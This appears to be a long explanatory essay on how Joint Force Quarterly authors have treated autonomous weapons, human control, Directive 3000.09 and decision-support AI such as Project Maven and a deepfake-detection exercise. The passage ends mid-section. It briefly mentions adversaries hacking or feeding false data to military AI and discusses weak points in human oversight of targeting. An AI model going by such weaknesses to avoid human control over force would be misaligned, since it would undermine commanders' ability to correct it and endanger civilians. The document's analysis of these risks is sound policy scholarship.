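# Joint Force Quarterly on military AI, autonomous weapons and human control

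## What is Joint Force Quarterly, and whose views does it print?

Joint Force Quarterly (JFQ) is a military journal that National Defense University (NDU) in Washington has published since 1993 for the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the highest-ranking officer in the US armed forces. It covers the joint force, meaning the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps and other services acting together under one command. Officers, teachers at military colleges, officials and outside scholars write for it on subjects from nuclear missiles to blood supplies. Since at least 2012, some of them have written about weapons that choose targets without a person, and about AI that helps commanders and their staffs analyze, plan and decide.

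America's top general publishes Joint Force Quarterly (JFQ). Referees review its articles, much as at an academic journal, and a Pentagon office has to clear them. Yet the founder told readers in the first issue not to expect the establishment view.

### Why Colin Powell founded it

William Eliason, a retired Air Force colonel who edited JFQ from 2010 to 2026, recounts in *Executive Summary* (2026) that a failed attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran in 1980 set off years of criticism of how the services worked together. In 1986, Congress passed the Goldwater–Nichols Act, which strengthened the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and ran the chain of command from the president through the defense secretary to the commanders of joint forces, bypassing the chiefs of the separate services. But the law could not by itself make officers who had spent their careers in one service think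 about the others.

General Colin Powell became Chairman in 1989. In a letter, *To the Editor*, Powell (2017) recalled reading the magazines of the individual services, finding them "correctly parochial", and wondering why the joint force had none. He called in the president of NDU, Vice Admiral Jack Baldwin, and asked for a plan within weeks. He wrote that he wanted "controversy, original writing, debate, an edge and Joint Force parochialism". Powell was replying to a column, *Executive Summary*, in which Eliason (2017) had credited Colonel Frederick Kiley and the managing editor Robert Silano with turning the idea into a working journal.

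The first issue supports the account in Powell's letter, which he wrote 24 years later and might have slanted in his own favor. His foreword to that issue of NDU Press' *Joint Force Quarterly* (1993) warned off anyone "looking for the establishment point of view or the conventional wisdom". It also gave the journal's purpose as spreading the word about "our team". Powell was asking for both open argument and advocacy of jointness, the habit of planning and fighting as one force, and he got some of each. The four service chiefs opened the issue with statements of support for joint warfare. Further in, Seth Cropsey, a former defense official, wrote about the limits of jointness, and the Harvard scholar Stephen Rosen argued that the armed forces need structured competition between the services. In NDU Press' *Joint Force Quarterly 93* (2019), Eliason pointed out that one of the first issue's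 authors was a second lieutenant, the lowest officer rank.

### Who reads it and who writes for it

Powell's staff aimed the journal at the middle of the officer corps. In 1993 they sent one copy for every two officers in joint posts, and one for every four majors, lieutenant colonels and their naval equivalents. The target was the same ten years later, when Silano, by then the editor, described the readers as officers between staff college and war college, "basically active duty O-4s and O-5s" (the pay grades of majors and lieutenant colonels), as Wagner reported in *National Defense University Publications Share Knowledge* (2003). The online audience is much larger. Eliason (2024), in *Executive Summary*, put it at more than half a million views an issue, but view counts don't show whether the readers are majors, students or casual visitors.

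Silano also told Wagner that military personnel sent in nearly 60 percent of submissions. NDU Press, the university's publishing house, invites manuscripts from the armed forces, policymakers, analysts, academics and civilians, American or foreign, but does not pay for them. Its *Manuscript Formatting Guide and Submission Instructions* specifies 3,000 to 5,000 words in plain English and warns against "Pentagonese".

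Issue 120, for the third quarter of 2026, shows the journal's range. Dialogue contains a speech by a serving under secretary and the editor's column. Forum carries the lead articles, including one by a Naval War College professor on how to set operational objectives. JPME Today is named after joint professional military education, which prepares officers to work across the services. Commentary contains arguments for particular reforms, and two of its three authors in this issue had recently graduated from one of NDU's colleges. Features, a history section called Recall, and book reviews follow. Some issues also have a section on joint doctrine, the official guidance on how the services fight together.

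Students can also get into the journal through two essay competitions, one named for the defense secretary and one for the Chairman. NDU Press' *Winners of the 2024 Essay Competitions* (2024) reports 97 entries in three categories, judged by 28 faculty members from 17 military colleges. JFQ prints the first-place essays, so some of what it publishes is prize-winning coursework, which can be very good but does not have the same authority as a career specialist's work. NDU Press postponed both competitions for the academic year 2026 and told students with strong essays to submit them directly to the journal.

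### Review, clearance and the disclaimer

JFQ uses double-blind peer review. Authors remove their names from the manuscript and do not learn who the referees are. According to NDU Press' *Getting Published in Joint Force Quarterly*, an editor first decides whether to send a paper out for review, and many are rejected at this stage. Most of the rest go to two or three referees, occasionally to just one. Referees can require an author to fix technical failings, but they do not vote on publication, which the editor in chief decides.

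Joint Force Quarterly accepts about one in five submissions. From 2016 to 2021 its acceptance rate ranged from 18 to 25 percent, and in 2021 the editors accepted 38 of 206 papers. The submission totals are less certain. Eliason wrote in 2024 that the journal receives more than 300 submissions a year, and in 2026 that it had received nearly 2,000 since the fall of 2010. The second figure is hard to reconcile with the 1,276 submissions that NDU Press lists for 2016 to 2021 alone.

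The journal's selection criteria differ from those of a university journal. The first one listed is the Chairman's "topical guidance", meaning the subjects the Chairman wants authors to take up. NDU Press's guide says that papers most often fail the "so what?" test, and that an accurate article with no clear solution or usable information is likely to be returned. This gives authors a strong reason to end with recommendations, whether or not the evidence supports them yet. But the guide also tells authors to look for problems "irrespective of Service perspective, conventional wisdom, or published doctrine", and says the Chairman encourages criticism.

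A decision on a submission can take five months or longer, and publication about six months more, so an article about AI may describe systems that are a year old by the time anyone reads it.

Every article also needs clearance from the Defense Office of Prepublication and Security Review, the Pentagon office that examines material before its public release. NDU Press states this requirement in the masthead of *Joint Force Quarterly* (2026), next to a disclaimer that the opinions are the authors' own and do not necessarily reflect the views of the Department of War or other federal agencies. (The Department of Defense has used the name Department of War since September 2025.) The first issue carried nearly the same disclaimer and, a few lines below it, a notice that the Secretary of Defense had approved the publication.

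Both statements were true, and little has changed. An article in JFQ is not official policy and binds nobody, and two authors can recommend opposite things. Three outside academics who sat on the editorial board in 1993, Richard Betts, Eliot Cohen and Aaron Friedberg, still sit on it in 2026. But the journal is not independent of the institution. General Dan Caine, the current Chairman, is its publisher, serving officers fill most of its advisory committee, public money pays for it, and many of its authors work for the department they write about. Omissions are harder to judge, because if an author drops a criticism to get through clearance, or never submits it, no outsider will know. An argument's presence in JFQ is therefore good evidence that people inside the system could make it in public, but readers can conclude much less from its absence.

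### How large the journal is, and its state in late 2026

AI is a small part of what JFQ has printed. In the editor's column of NDU Press' *Joint Force Quarterly 119* (2026), Eliason counted some 1,732 articles by at least 2,400 authors, filling nearly 11,000 pages over 84 issues. That is about 20 articles an issue, but he had earlier given 12 to 16 as the usual number, so the count probably includes book reviews and other short pieces. Two of the twelve full articles in issue 120 are about AI, one on data analysis in war and the other on getting blood to field hospitals. The rest cover topics such as the demotion of an Air Force general during the Vietnam War, the command of air defenses in Alaska, and the use of the carrier *Kitty Hawk* as a floating base in 2001.

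Eliason gave these figures when he announced the retirement of Jeffrey Smotherman, the executive editor, who had worked on the 84 issues and spent more than 25 years at NDU Press. In the same column he announced a cut in printing, which he blamed on tight budgets and the move to digital reading. JFQ's distribution had already fallen from some 33,800 copies in 1993 to about a third of that by 2024. From issue 120 on, NDU Press prints only a small number of copies, mainly for the military colleges, the Joint Staff and the staffs of the major commands. Issue 120 was Eliason's last, after nearly 16 years and 60 issues.

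The journal also no longer comes out every quarter. NDU Press posted the articles of issue 119, dated to the fourth quarter of 2025, between late December and 9 January. Eliason had told readers to expect the next issue after the New Year, but it came out on 8 and 9 September 2026 as the third-quarter issue. JFQ therefore published no articles for eight months and has no issue for the first or second quarter of 2026, although the issue numbers are consecutive. Eliason doesn't explain the gap in either of his columns. On 2 December 2026, the archive page of NDU Press' *Joint Force Quarterly* (2026) still listed issue 120 as the current one.

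### PRISM and the institute's papers

Writers often cite two other sets of NDU publications as if they were JFQ. One is *PRISM*, a separate journal on what its editors call complex operations, such as reconstruction, counterinsurgency and irregular warfare. NDU Press published it from December 2009, according to its library record (NDU Press, 2009). The Irregular Warfare Center, another defense department body, took it over on 3 September 2024 (Irregular Warfare Center, *The IWC Proudly Assumes Publishing of PRISM*) and published its first issue as sole owner a year later (Irregular Warfare Center, 2025). An older *PRISM* article on AI therefore has NDU's name on it even though JFQ's editors never handled it.

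The papers of NDU's Institute for National Strategic Studies (INSS) are easier to confuse with JFQ. Scholars and practitioners affiliated with the institute write the research monographs in *Strategic Perspectives*, and the institute also has a series of policy briefs, *Strategic Forums*. NDU Press publishes both series as well as JFQ, and announces them all in the same feed. In July 2025, for instance, a brief on drones and bioweapons went up one week after a full issue of the journal, and a reader could easily mistake it for another JFQ article.

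The institute's ties to JFQ make their publications harder to tell apart. The institute was JFQ's named publisher in 1993. In the *Executive Summary* for issue 114 (2024), Eliason still referred to the institute's head as "my director", and the institute's website lists JFQ under INSS's *Research and Commentary*. Readers can tell the publications apart because only JFQ articles have an issue number, which is given with a quarter and a year.

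### Autonomous weapons and the loop

JFQ's authors use several terms for how much a machine does by itself, and the US government's definitions are the best place to start. They come from the 2023 version of the Department of Defense's policy directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention" by a person (quoted in Congressional Research Service, 2026). "Engage" here means attack. For example, a drone might fly over an area, look for vehicles of a certain type and strike the ones it finds, with nobody choosing among them. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or the specific groups of targets, that a person has selected. Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020) includes "fire and forget" weapons in this category. A pilot might pick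 out an aircraft, launch a missile and turn away while the missile steers itself to that aircraft.

The "loop" is the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking. Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) matches each position of the human to a kind of weapon:

| Position of the human | What it means | Kind of weapon | Everyday comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
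| In the loop | A person must choose or approve the target | Semi-autonomous | A banking app that prepares a payment and waits for the owner's approval |
| On the loop | The machine acts by itself, but a person can watch and stop it | Human-supervised autonomous | Cruise control, which the driver can cancel with the brake |
| Out of the loop | The machine acts with no further part for a person | Fully autonomous | An airbag, which inflates without asking anyone |

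A person "in the loop" may not control the weapon all the way to impact. For example, a pilot who fires a missile chooses the target but may be unable to call the missile back. A person "on the loop" can step in only with enough time and enough information to notice that something is going wrong. Older JFQ articles often use "lethal autonomous robot" where the directive uses "autonomous weapon system".

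## What have its authors argued about weapons that choose their own targets?

Two JFQ authors have made the case for autonomous weapons. In 2012, an Army lawyer argued that the law of armed conflict, the international rules on how war may be fought, would permit them in most circumstances. In 2017, an analyst on the Joint Staff argued that the Pentagon's review process could keep them safe enough to use. Both wanted limits rather than a ban. The Pentagon issued its policy on these weapons, Directive 3000.09, a few weeks after the first article, and President Trump has now ordered an update.

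### Why Thurnher expected militaries to want them

In *No One at the Controls* (2012), Major Jeffrey Thurnher gave three reasons for using autonomous weapons. First, a remotely operated drone still needs scores of people, including pilots, technicians and intelligence analysts, and he expected budget cuts to shrink the force. Second, he thought future battles would move too fast for human controllers, so a military without autonomous weapons might lose to one that had them. Third, an enemy can jam the link between a drone and its operator, which makes the drone useless unless it can operate on its own.

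Staffing is the weakest of these reasons to let a machine choose targets, because software that flies and searches by itself saves labor even if a person still picks every target. Jamming is a better reason, but a missile can fly without a communications link toward a target that a person selected before launch. The machine has to choose only when targets appear after the link is lost, or faster than people can react. Thurnher's example of the Phalanx, a gun on US warships that finds, tracks and destroys incoming missiles, supports the argument from speed well.

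His evidence that the technology was close was weaker. He relied on IBM's Watson, which had won a television quiz, and on Google's driverless cars, which had covered about 140,000 miles with occasional human help. Neither system had to recognize people who were hiding from it. Machine vision has improved enormously since 2012, so his claim is more plausible now than his evidence made it then. His legal argument depends less on the state of the technology.

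### The four legal principles

**Military necessity** limits attacks to targets that offer a definite military advantage. Thurnher expected commanders to program the machine with specific targets or types of target, and its attacks would meet this requirement if everything on the list was a valid military objective. This works for tanks, which are military by nature, but less well for a truck or a bridge, which may be a valid target only because of how the enemy is using it that day. Thurnher saw a difficulty with targets not on the list, for example when robots go to help troops under attack. He thought self-defense would usually justify firing at such targets, but that commanders might still want to forbid it.

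Under the principle of **distinction**, attackers must tell combatants from civilians. Thurnher expected image recognition to identify uniforms and other markings consistently, though he cited no test results. He conceded that fighters without uniforms would be as hard for a robot to identify as for a soldier. But he argued that a commander could order a robot to hold fire until someone shot at it, because it has no life to protect. This is one of his best points, though waiting gives up the advantage of speed, and a robot under fire in a crowd still has to identify who is shooting.

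**Proportionality** forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the expected military advantage. An attack is judged by what a reasonable commander would have decided beforehand, regardless of the actual death toll. Thurnher admitted that it was unclear whether a robot's decision could meet a standard written for people. He suggested that commanders could use the weapons where the law tolerates more collateral damage, such as against very valuable targets, or set a limit on expected civilian casualties above which the machine would need human approval.

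He found the ban on **unnecessary suffering** the easiest to address. It covers weapons and ammunition designed to cause needless injury, such as warheads filled with glass. A robot that fires standard ammunition in the standard way causes the same wounds as a soldier would.

### Why a fixed limit on civilian deaths can fail

An invented example shows the problem with the casualty limit. A commander sends an armed drone to patrol a road and sets the limit at five expected civilian deaths. The drone may fire without a person's approval up to that limit, but needs approval to exceed it.

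| Target | Expected civilian deaths | Result under the limit | Would the strike be proportionate? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An army truck carrying tents | 4 | The drone fires | Almost certainly not |
| A launcher about to fire missiles at a city | 7 | The drone waits for approval | Quite possibly |

The limit gives the wrong result for the truck because it counts the civilians and leaves out the value of the target. The delay over the launcher is less serious, since a person can still approve that strike if the link works and there is time, whereas nobody reviews the strike on the truck.

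Critics doubted whether a robot could weigh proportionality "holistically". Thurnher replied that the commander's orders about acceptable damage might supply the judgment needed, and that the law requires only that attackers balance military advantage against expected harm. But a single number for acceptable damage leaves out the military advantage.

Thurnher proposed setting the limit for a specific mission, which helps if all the targets are alike. A commander could also set one for each type of target, say zero for trucks and ten for launchers. But a launcher that has used up its missiles is worth less than a loaded one, and a truck may be carrying the last ammunition for a unit about to attack. The commander must either set the limit low enough for the least valuable target of each type or let the machine estimate military advantage. He was unsure that the law would allow a machine to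 make that judgment.

### Objections and controls

Thurnher answered three other objections. Some critics argued that the law assumes humans make life-and-death decisions, and that removing them would be morally wrong. He replied that the law had adapted to submarines, helicopters and nuclear weapons. That is true, but people decided when to use all of those, so the precedents show only that the law is flexible and don't answer the moral objection.

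Others feared that nobody would be accountable for an unlawful attack. Thurnher answered that the law does not require a guilty individual and that the state would be responsible, as it is when a sophisticated mine goes off wrongly. The Geneva Conventions oblige states to prosecute people who commit grave breaches, but those are willful acts, so a malfunction might leave nobody to charge. His answer is reasonable as law, but it gives victims' families little of the accountability the critics wanted.

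The remaining objection was that autonomous weapons are like blinding lasers, which states have banned as abhorrent. Thurnher pointed out that people object to lasers because of the injury they cause, whereas an autonomous weapon differs from an ordinary one in who controls it. That defeats the comparison, but states could still ban autonomous weapons for another reason.

He called the objections strong and the law unsettled, and so he asked commanders for more than he thought the law required:

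- They should build the rules of engagement into the software, update them quickly, and recall any machine that can't receive updates in the field.
- They should choose places with few civilians, such as underwater or the demilitarized zone in Korea, or else reserve the weapons for very valuable targets.
- They should prefer intense fighting against a declared enemy force to counterinsurgency, where civilians and fighters are hard to tell apart.
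- They should keep a way to stop or recall the machine, and make it seek approval in defined cases from a person who understands the situation and is not "merely a rubber stamp".

These controls conflict with his reasons for wanting the weapons. If the enemy has jammed the link, nobody can recall the machine or approve a strike. The machine can then hold fire, which means the jamming has worked, or fire without approval, which defeats the approval rule. Thurnher doesn't say which it should do. He also recommends using the weapons underwater, though he notes that underwater systems may be the hardest to update.

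In *We Shot the Wrong People*, an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, Ray Ramos (2026) drew a similar line between places, arguing that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean but should not decide whom to kill in close ground combat. As a Ranger platoon leader in Afghanistan in 2009, Ramos authorized fire on the wrong location when radio intercepts, snipers and machine gunners all seemed to agree, and two Rangers were wounded. People made this mistake, and Ramos accepts that AI that flagged contradictions in the reports might have helped. The story still counts against Thurnher's exception for valuable targets, which applies regardless of geography, because a target's value can justify more risk to civilians but does not make the target easier to recognize.

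### Hall's safety review

When Brian Hall (2017) wrote *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety*, the Pentagon already had a policy, and the practical problem was how to check a weapon before anyone used it. Hall, a retired Air Force colonel working for the Joint Staff, thought people mistook autonomy for independent thought. He described autonomy as a capability that helps a person and a machine accomplish a mission together, with or without human intervention at a given moment.

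Hall borrowed a scale from a 2015 Pentagon technology report. At the "tightly coupled" end, a machine alerts a soldier to a threat and the soldier acts. At the "loosely coupled" end, an aircraft strikes while out of contact with its operators. One system can move along the scale during a single mission as its link drops and returns. The scale is more realistic than sorting machines into fixed types, but it can make human control sound stronger than it is, because the human in a "human-machine system" may be unable to do anything at the moment of attack.

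He acknowledged that an enemy might hack the weapon or feed it false data, and that the machine would lack the common sense to notice. He also acknowledged that operators found it increasingly hard to predict how a system would perform against an enemy who adapts.

Hall relied for protection on the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), which the Joint Staff used to check and approve what the services said they needed. The organization proposing a weapon first had to decide whether the benefit justified the risks, and the planned use had to comply with policy and law. A joint safety review then covered storage, handling, transport and use. Developers wrote the safety requirements into a formal document before full engineering work began, and military lawyers reviewed the purchase. A weapon that missed a required safety threshold could lose its approval.

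Hall included a table of sample performance measures, each with a minimum and a goal:

| What the system must do | Minimum | Goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pass on usable tracking data about a target | 2 minutes | Near real time |
| Pass on a target's biographical and physical details | 10 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Receive target data | Within line of sight | Beyond line of sight |
| Keep the delay in the data short | 5 seconds | 2 seconds |

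None of these would detect an attack on the wrong target. If a drone mistook a farmer for an enemy commander and passed on the farmer's description in four seconds, it would still beat the goal. Hall comes closest to measuring accuracy by requiring that the tracking data be of "decision quality", but sets no error rate for it.

The table is only an illustration, so it is weak evidence about real programs. But the three kinds of requirement that Hall thought should be mandatory (protecting friendly personnel, surviving attack, and fitting into military data networks) don't measure mistaken identity either. He called for rigorous testing, which could reveal such errors, but a test needs a pass mark, such as a limit on the share of attacks that hit the wrong object in trials with decoys and simulated civilians.

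On 20 August 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered an end to JCIDS, the process Hall relied on, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform memo* (2025). A version dated 7 November, the Department of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), gave the Joint Staff 120 days to rescind the JCIDS manuals. The services now approve most of their own requirements, and the joint council that used to approve them instead ranks the military's main operational problems each year. A new board matches money to those problems, a new engineering office runs experiments with industry, and a reserve fund pays for promising results.

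This replaces the old way of setting priorities, but the memo does not mention weapon safety reviews. They may well continue, since Hall also cited a separate Pentagon instruction on them and the Joint Staff must keep any JCIDS function required by law. The memo also directs the services to remove low-value reviews and certifications, but it does not define low value. We therefore can't assume that Hall's confidence in the "current review processes" still applies in 2026.

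### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is separate from JCIDS, although its 2023 text still requires developers to follow the JCIDS manual on system safety. Under the policy, autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must test the weapons under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. A weapon must also keep its attacks within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from an operator. This settles part of the problem Thurnher left open, because a jammed weapon that can't stay within its limits has to stop.

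Most new autonomous weapons also need senior approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs take part in both decisions, with the research chief joining the first and the acquisition chief the second. Before development, these officials must verify that the design and planned use account for "risks to non-targets". This requirement addresses the danger of a wrong target more directly than any of Hall's sample measures, but it sets no numerical threshold, and the directive asks for "acceptable levels" of unintended attacks rather than none.

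Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, and so are supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by firing at objects such as incoming missiles. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need, although the Congressional Research Service notes that Congress now requires notice of any waiver.

"Appropriate human judgment" covers how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but does not require a person to approve each shot. In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can vary with the weapon and the kind of warfare. Many campaigners and some governments prefer "meaningful human control", whose meaning is also disputed. Its stricter versions require a person to assess each attack and be able to stop it.

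Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy any radar of a certain model inside a 20-kilometer square during the next two hours. The commander has checked the area for civilians, and the drone has passed its tests. This could satisfy the directive even though nobody approves the individual strikes. It would fail a strict test of meaningful human control but might pass a looser one because of the limits on place, time and target. The main difference between the standards is often how much a person must know about a particular attack, and the US wording lets the Pentagon decide that. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the department for keeping that wording in its revision without clearing up ambiguities from 2012.

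### Where the directive stands now

Thurnher had written that the United States was committed "at the moment" to keeping a human in the loop for lethal decisions. The Department of Defense's original directive, *DoDD 3000.09*, which Deputy Secretary Ashton Carter signed on 21 November 2012, did not require this. The department made only administrative changes to the directive in May 2017. A month later, Hall called the policy "relevant and authoritative" but wanted it reviewed to account for technologies expected within five years. He warned that without a review, the United States might lose its advantage to adversaries or have safeguards too weak to prevent unintended attacks.

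The full revision came in January 2023. In *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, Garamone (2023) reported for the department's news service that the core remained unchanged. One addition was a requirement that relevant personnel be able to understand and audit the technology and its data. Scharre (2023), who had led the group that drafted the first version, linked this requirement to the rise of deep learning, whose workings are often hard to explain.

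In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, Trump gave the defense secretary 90 days to issue the next revision and ordered a review every year after that. The 2012 version had to be renewed, canceled or certified as current within five years. The deadline for the new revision fell on 3 September, but by early December there was no public sign of it, so the 2023 version appears to remain in force. The department must notify Congress of any change within 30 days, but it need not do so publicly.

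It is hard to tell from the memorandum what will change. Trump wants faster adoption of AI and systems that are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", with controllable meaning that people can monitor and correct them. He does not repeat the human-judgment standard or order its removal. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth with concerns that a rapid update could shorten testing or weaken commanders' ability to exercise judgment. A Senate committee has since approved a bill that would put the human-judgment standard into law, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

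Hegseth also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the military's scattered drone programs. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports a target of October 2027 for its first operations. Any drones that select their own targets will normally come under the directive, though more drones won't necessarily mean more autonomous weapons.

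Software that picks targets for other weapons is harder to classify, because the directive does not cover autonomous systems that aren't weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat as a weapon in its own right the whole chain of software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike.

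## What have its authors argued about AI that helps people analyze, plan and decide?

Decision-support AI sorts information or proposes options while a person makes the decision. Software that suggests targets is one example. In 2018 and 2020, JFQ authors recommended decision-support AI because they thought people could no longer keep up with the data. By 2025, the journal had also published an account of officers who made a wrong decision with a questionable AI tool available to them.

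### More data than analysts can use

In *Intelligence in a Data-Driven Age* (2018), Cortney Weinbaum of the RAND Corporation, a research organization, and Lieutenant General John Shanahan, then in the Pentagon's intelligence office, started from the problem of too much data. The Pentagon planned to buy thousands of uncrewed aircraft, ships and vehicles but had no clear plan for analyzing what they would collect. Data already came in too many formats and sat in systems that did not connect, so an analyst might have a drone's video of a truck and never find the intercepted phone call about the same truck.

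Shanahan was leading Project Maven, which the Pentagon had begun in 2017 to address part of this problem. The deputy defense secretary had told the team to start with drone video and find computer vision software that could do some of the watching. Such software can mark every truck in hours of footage, and an analyst then works out which trucks matter.

Weinbaum and Shanahan gave no figures for how many objects Maven's software found or missed. They relied mostly on their own experience, which is good evidence that the data problem was real, but Shanahan led Maven and so was not an impartial judge of whether it would work.

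Maven did grow, and according to Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) in *What is Human in Judgment*, 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the later Maven Smart System to match a targeting cell from the Iraq War that had needed more than 2,000. US Central Command reportedly used the system heavily in the 2026 war against Iran, getting information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. The savings in staff and time are large, but these figures don't measure how often the targets were wrong.

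Weinbaum and Shanahan used the "OODA loop" of Colonel John Boyd, an Air Force theorist, to explain the value of speed. In this cycle, a fighting force observes what is happening, orients itself by making sense of it, decides and acts. If one side completes the cycle faster, its opponent keeps reacting to a situation that has already changed.

They expected machine learning to shorten observing and orienting in particular, which could give a person more time to think. Suppose a missile will hit a base in ten minutes and the staff need eight to work out what it is and where it is going, leaving the commander two minutes to choose a response. If software does the staff's work in one minute, the commander has nine.

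But they also suggested that a machine could start a response by itself, within "a predetermined set of approved parameters", before an operator had time to read the alert. The commander in the example would then have no time to decide, having already done so days or months earlier when approving the parameters. Thurnher's preset limit on civilian deaths works the same way. Weinbaum and Shanahan didn't say who would approve the parameters or which responses they had in mind, though blocking a computer connection is very different from firing a missile.

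They warned that a machine-learning system can be a "black box" whose answers its operators can't explain, and that the effects of this in national security were untested. An enemy could also feed the system altered data. Under their own plan, algorithms might be allowed to read secret files that the analysts using them are not cleared to see. An analyst would then be unable to check the evidence for a conclusion, even if the software could explain it perfectly. They asked how far to trust machines in this situation and how to audit them, but did not give an answer.

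They called over-reliance on technology the "Achilles' heel" of their proposal. An enemy in the mountains of Afghanistan may produce too little data for the systems to work with, and a powerful enemy may find a way to blind them. They therefore proposed keeping analysts and soldiers who are good at low-tech methods. That is a sensible precaution against a system that stops working, but it helps less when a system keeps running and gives a plausible wrong answer, because nobody knows to switch to the old methods.

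Weinbaum and Shanahan end their article by leaving the intelligence agencies to answer whether countries will slow their machines "to the speed of human thought" to keep a person in the loop, or press ahead for fear that their adversaries will.

### AI across the seven joint functions

Two years later, three officers of the Army Reserve and Air National Guard widened the subject from intelligence to everything a joint force does. In *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems Across the Seven Joint Functions*, Ray, Forgey and Mathias (2020) worried that the services were not learning from one another. As of summer 2018, each still seemed to be "going it alone", and the Air Force had more than 600 projects that involved AI.

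The joint functions are the headings under which US doctrine groups the tasks of a force. Ray and colleagues went through them one at a time:

| Joint function | What it covers | An example of AI or automation from the article |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Command and control | Directing forces and managing risk | Drafting possible plans for a commander |
| Intelligence | Collecting and interpreting information | Recognizing objects in images |
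| Fires | Attacking targets, by lethal or other means | Shooting down incoming artillery rounds |
| Movement and maneuver | Getting into a better position than the enemy | An underwater vehicle that runs for five months without refueling |
| Protection | Keeping people, bases and supply lines safe | Driverless trucks that follow a crewed one |
| Sustainment | Supply, maintenance, personnel and health care | Predicting engine failures |
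| Information | Using information to influence others and support decisions | None |

The last row has an empty cell because Ray and colleagues quoted several generals on the importance of information but described no use of AI for it. They were most confident about sustainment, where they expected some of the likeliest early successes. A Department of Veterans Affairs program had already used health records to identify nearly 7,000 veterans at risk of suicide.

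They applied their method most carefully to intelligence, which they split into six kinds of work, from planning to feedback, and judged each separately. They expected people to keep doing most of the planning. Machines could take over the routine distribution of reports fairly easily, but commanders would need time to get used to software that ranked what to collect. They saw the best prospects in processing, which turns raw images and signals into something an analyst can use.

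Their evidence for this was ImageNet, a public collection of more than 14 million links to labeled pictures. Many recognition tools had reached 97.3 percent accuracy on it, which they called far better than the average person. But most people and objects in public photos aren't deliberately hidden, and at that accuracy a tool still mislabels 27 pictures in every thousand. Ray and colleagues wanted staff to check the output until they had "an acceptable level of confidence" in it, but didn't say what level would be acceptable or how to measure it.

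Some Joint Force Quarterly contributors thought AI could help with command and control by giving commanders a fuller picture of events, proposing plans, and helping with distinction and proportionality. They pointed to software that analyzed more than 90,000 Facebook posts a day from Islamic State and its sympathizers, far more than a team of people could read. They also credited such systems with "potentially unbiased analyses". That is optimistic, because software trained on skewed data usually repeats the skew.

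They thought the hard part was using the machine's speed while still being able to give it new orders. They quoted Andrew Massie, a writer on autonomy, who compared the problem to ordinary delegation, in which a commander sets bounds and a subordinate who gets close to one reports back for guidance.

The comparison is useful but overstates what the machine can do. A lieutenant with orders to hold a bridge will call headquarters if refugees start to cross it, even if the orders don't mention them. Most software in 2020 would have alerted headquarters only to conditions someone had programmed it to detect. Newer AI models can detect things that nobody listed, but a commander can't count on them to do it every time.

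Ray and colleagues summarized the US position as "a person, not a machine, has the ultimate decisionmaking authority". They acknowledged that US policy does not require a person to approve each shot, so the summary can be true only if a person can exercise "ultimate" authority in advance, for a whole class of cases.

To remedy the lack of sharing, they wanted to add a cell of AI specialists to the joint manning documents, which list the posts in joint organizations. Officers, warrant officers and senior sergeants would fill the cell and pass on what had worked elsewhere. They modeled the idea on the Army's 2003 decision to put knowledge-management specialists in its brigades, but offered no evidence that those specialists had improved anything, so the precedent shows only that the Army can create such posts. A cell might well spread lessons between headquarters, but it could not by itself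 connect the separate databases that Ray and colleagues saw as a critical obstacle to AI in intelligence. They hoped the Pentagon's new Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which Shanahan went on to lead, would be a start.

### A doubtful tool and not enough time

*Finding Deepfakes* (Brennan, Sutherlin and colleagues, 2025) describes a 90-minute tabletop exercise in September 2023, in which a class at NDU's College of Information and Cyberspace practiced with a tool that might be wrong. In a tabletop exercise, players talk through a crisis while a moderator gives them new developments. The technology investor IQT and the law firm Luminos.Law designed this one, and as far as the authors know, it was the first of its kind in a Defense Department classroom. The college's students are typically lieutenant colonels, colonels and their naval and civilian equivalents.

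The players acted as an incident team at a US intelligence agency. Their seven roles were data scientist, senior analyst, deputy director, foreign liaison officer, and advisers on law and privacy, on communications, and on information security. In the scenario, the agency's analysts had used an AI tool called FakeFinder to judge whether an important video was a deepfake, a fake made or altered with AI. Then a report came in that the tool performed badly. As the team discussed the report, the moderator raised the stakes by adding that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan was imminent.

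Colonel Lisa Pagano-Wallace, who had worked in Air Force intelligence for 20 years, played the senior analyst. She distrusted FakeFinder from the start. She tried to keep the team's stated confidence in the video at medium or low and to give human analysts time to check the tool's result. She also wanted any mistake to be attributed to the tool rather than to her analysts, which brought her into conflict with the data scientist. The team argued over the danger of staying silent, went ahead with the intelligence and was wrong. The president's senior adviser, a character in the game, rebuked them sharply.

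As deputy director, Commander Hermie Mendoza cared more about finding a way forward and being open about the failure than about whose fault it was. Afterward, she worried that people trust a machine more the longer they use it, which makes it harder to act when the machine goes wrong.

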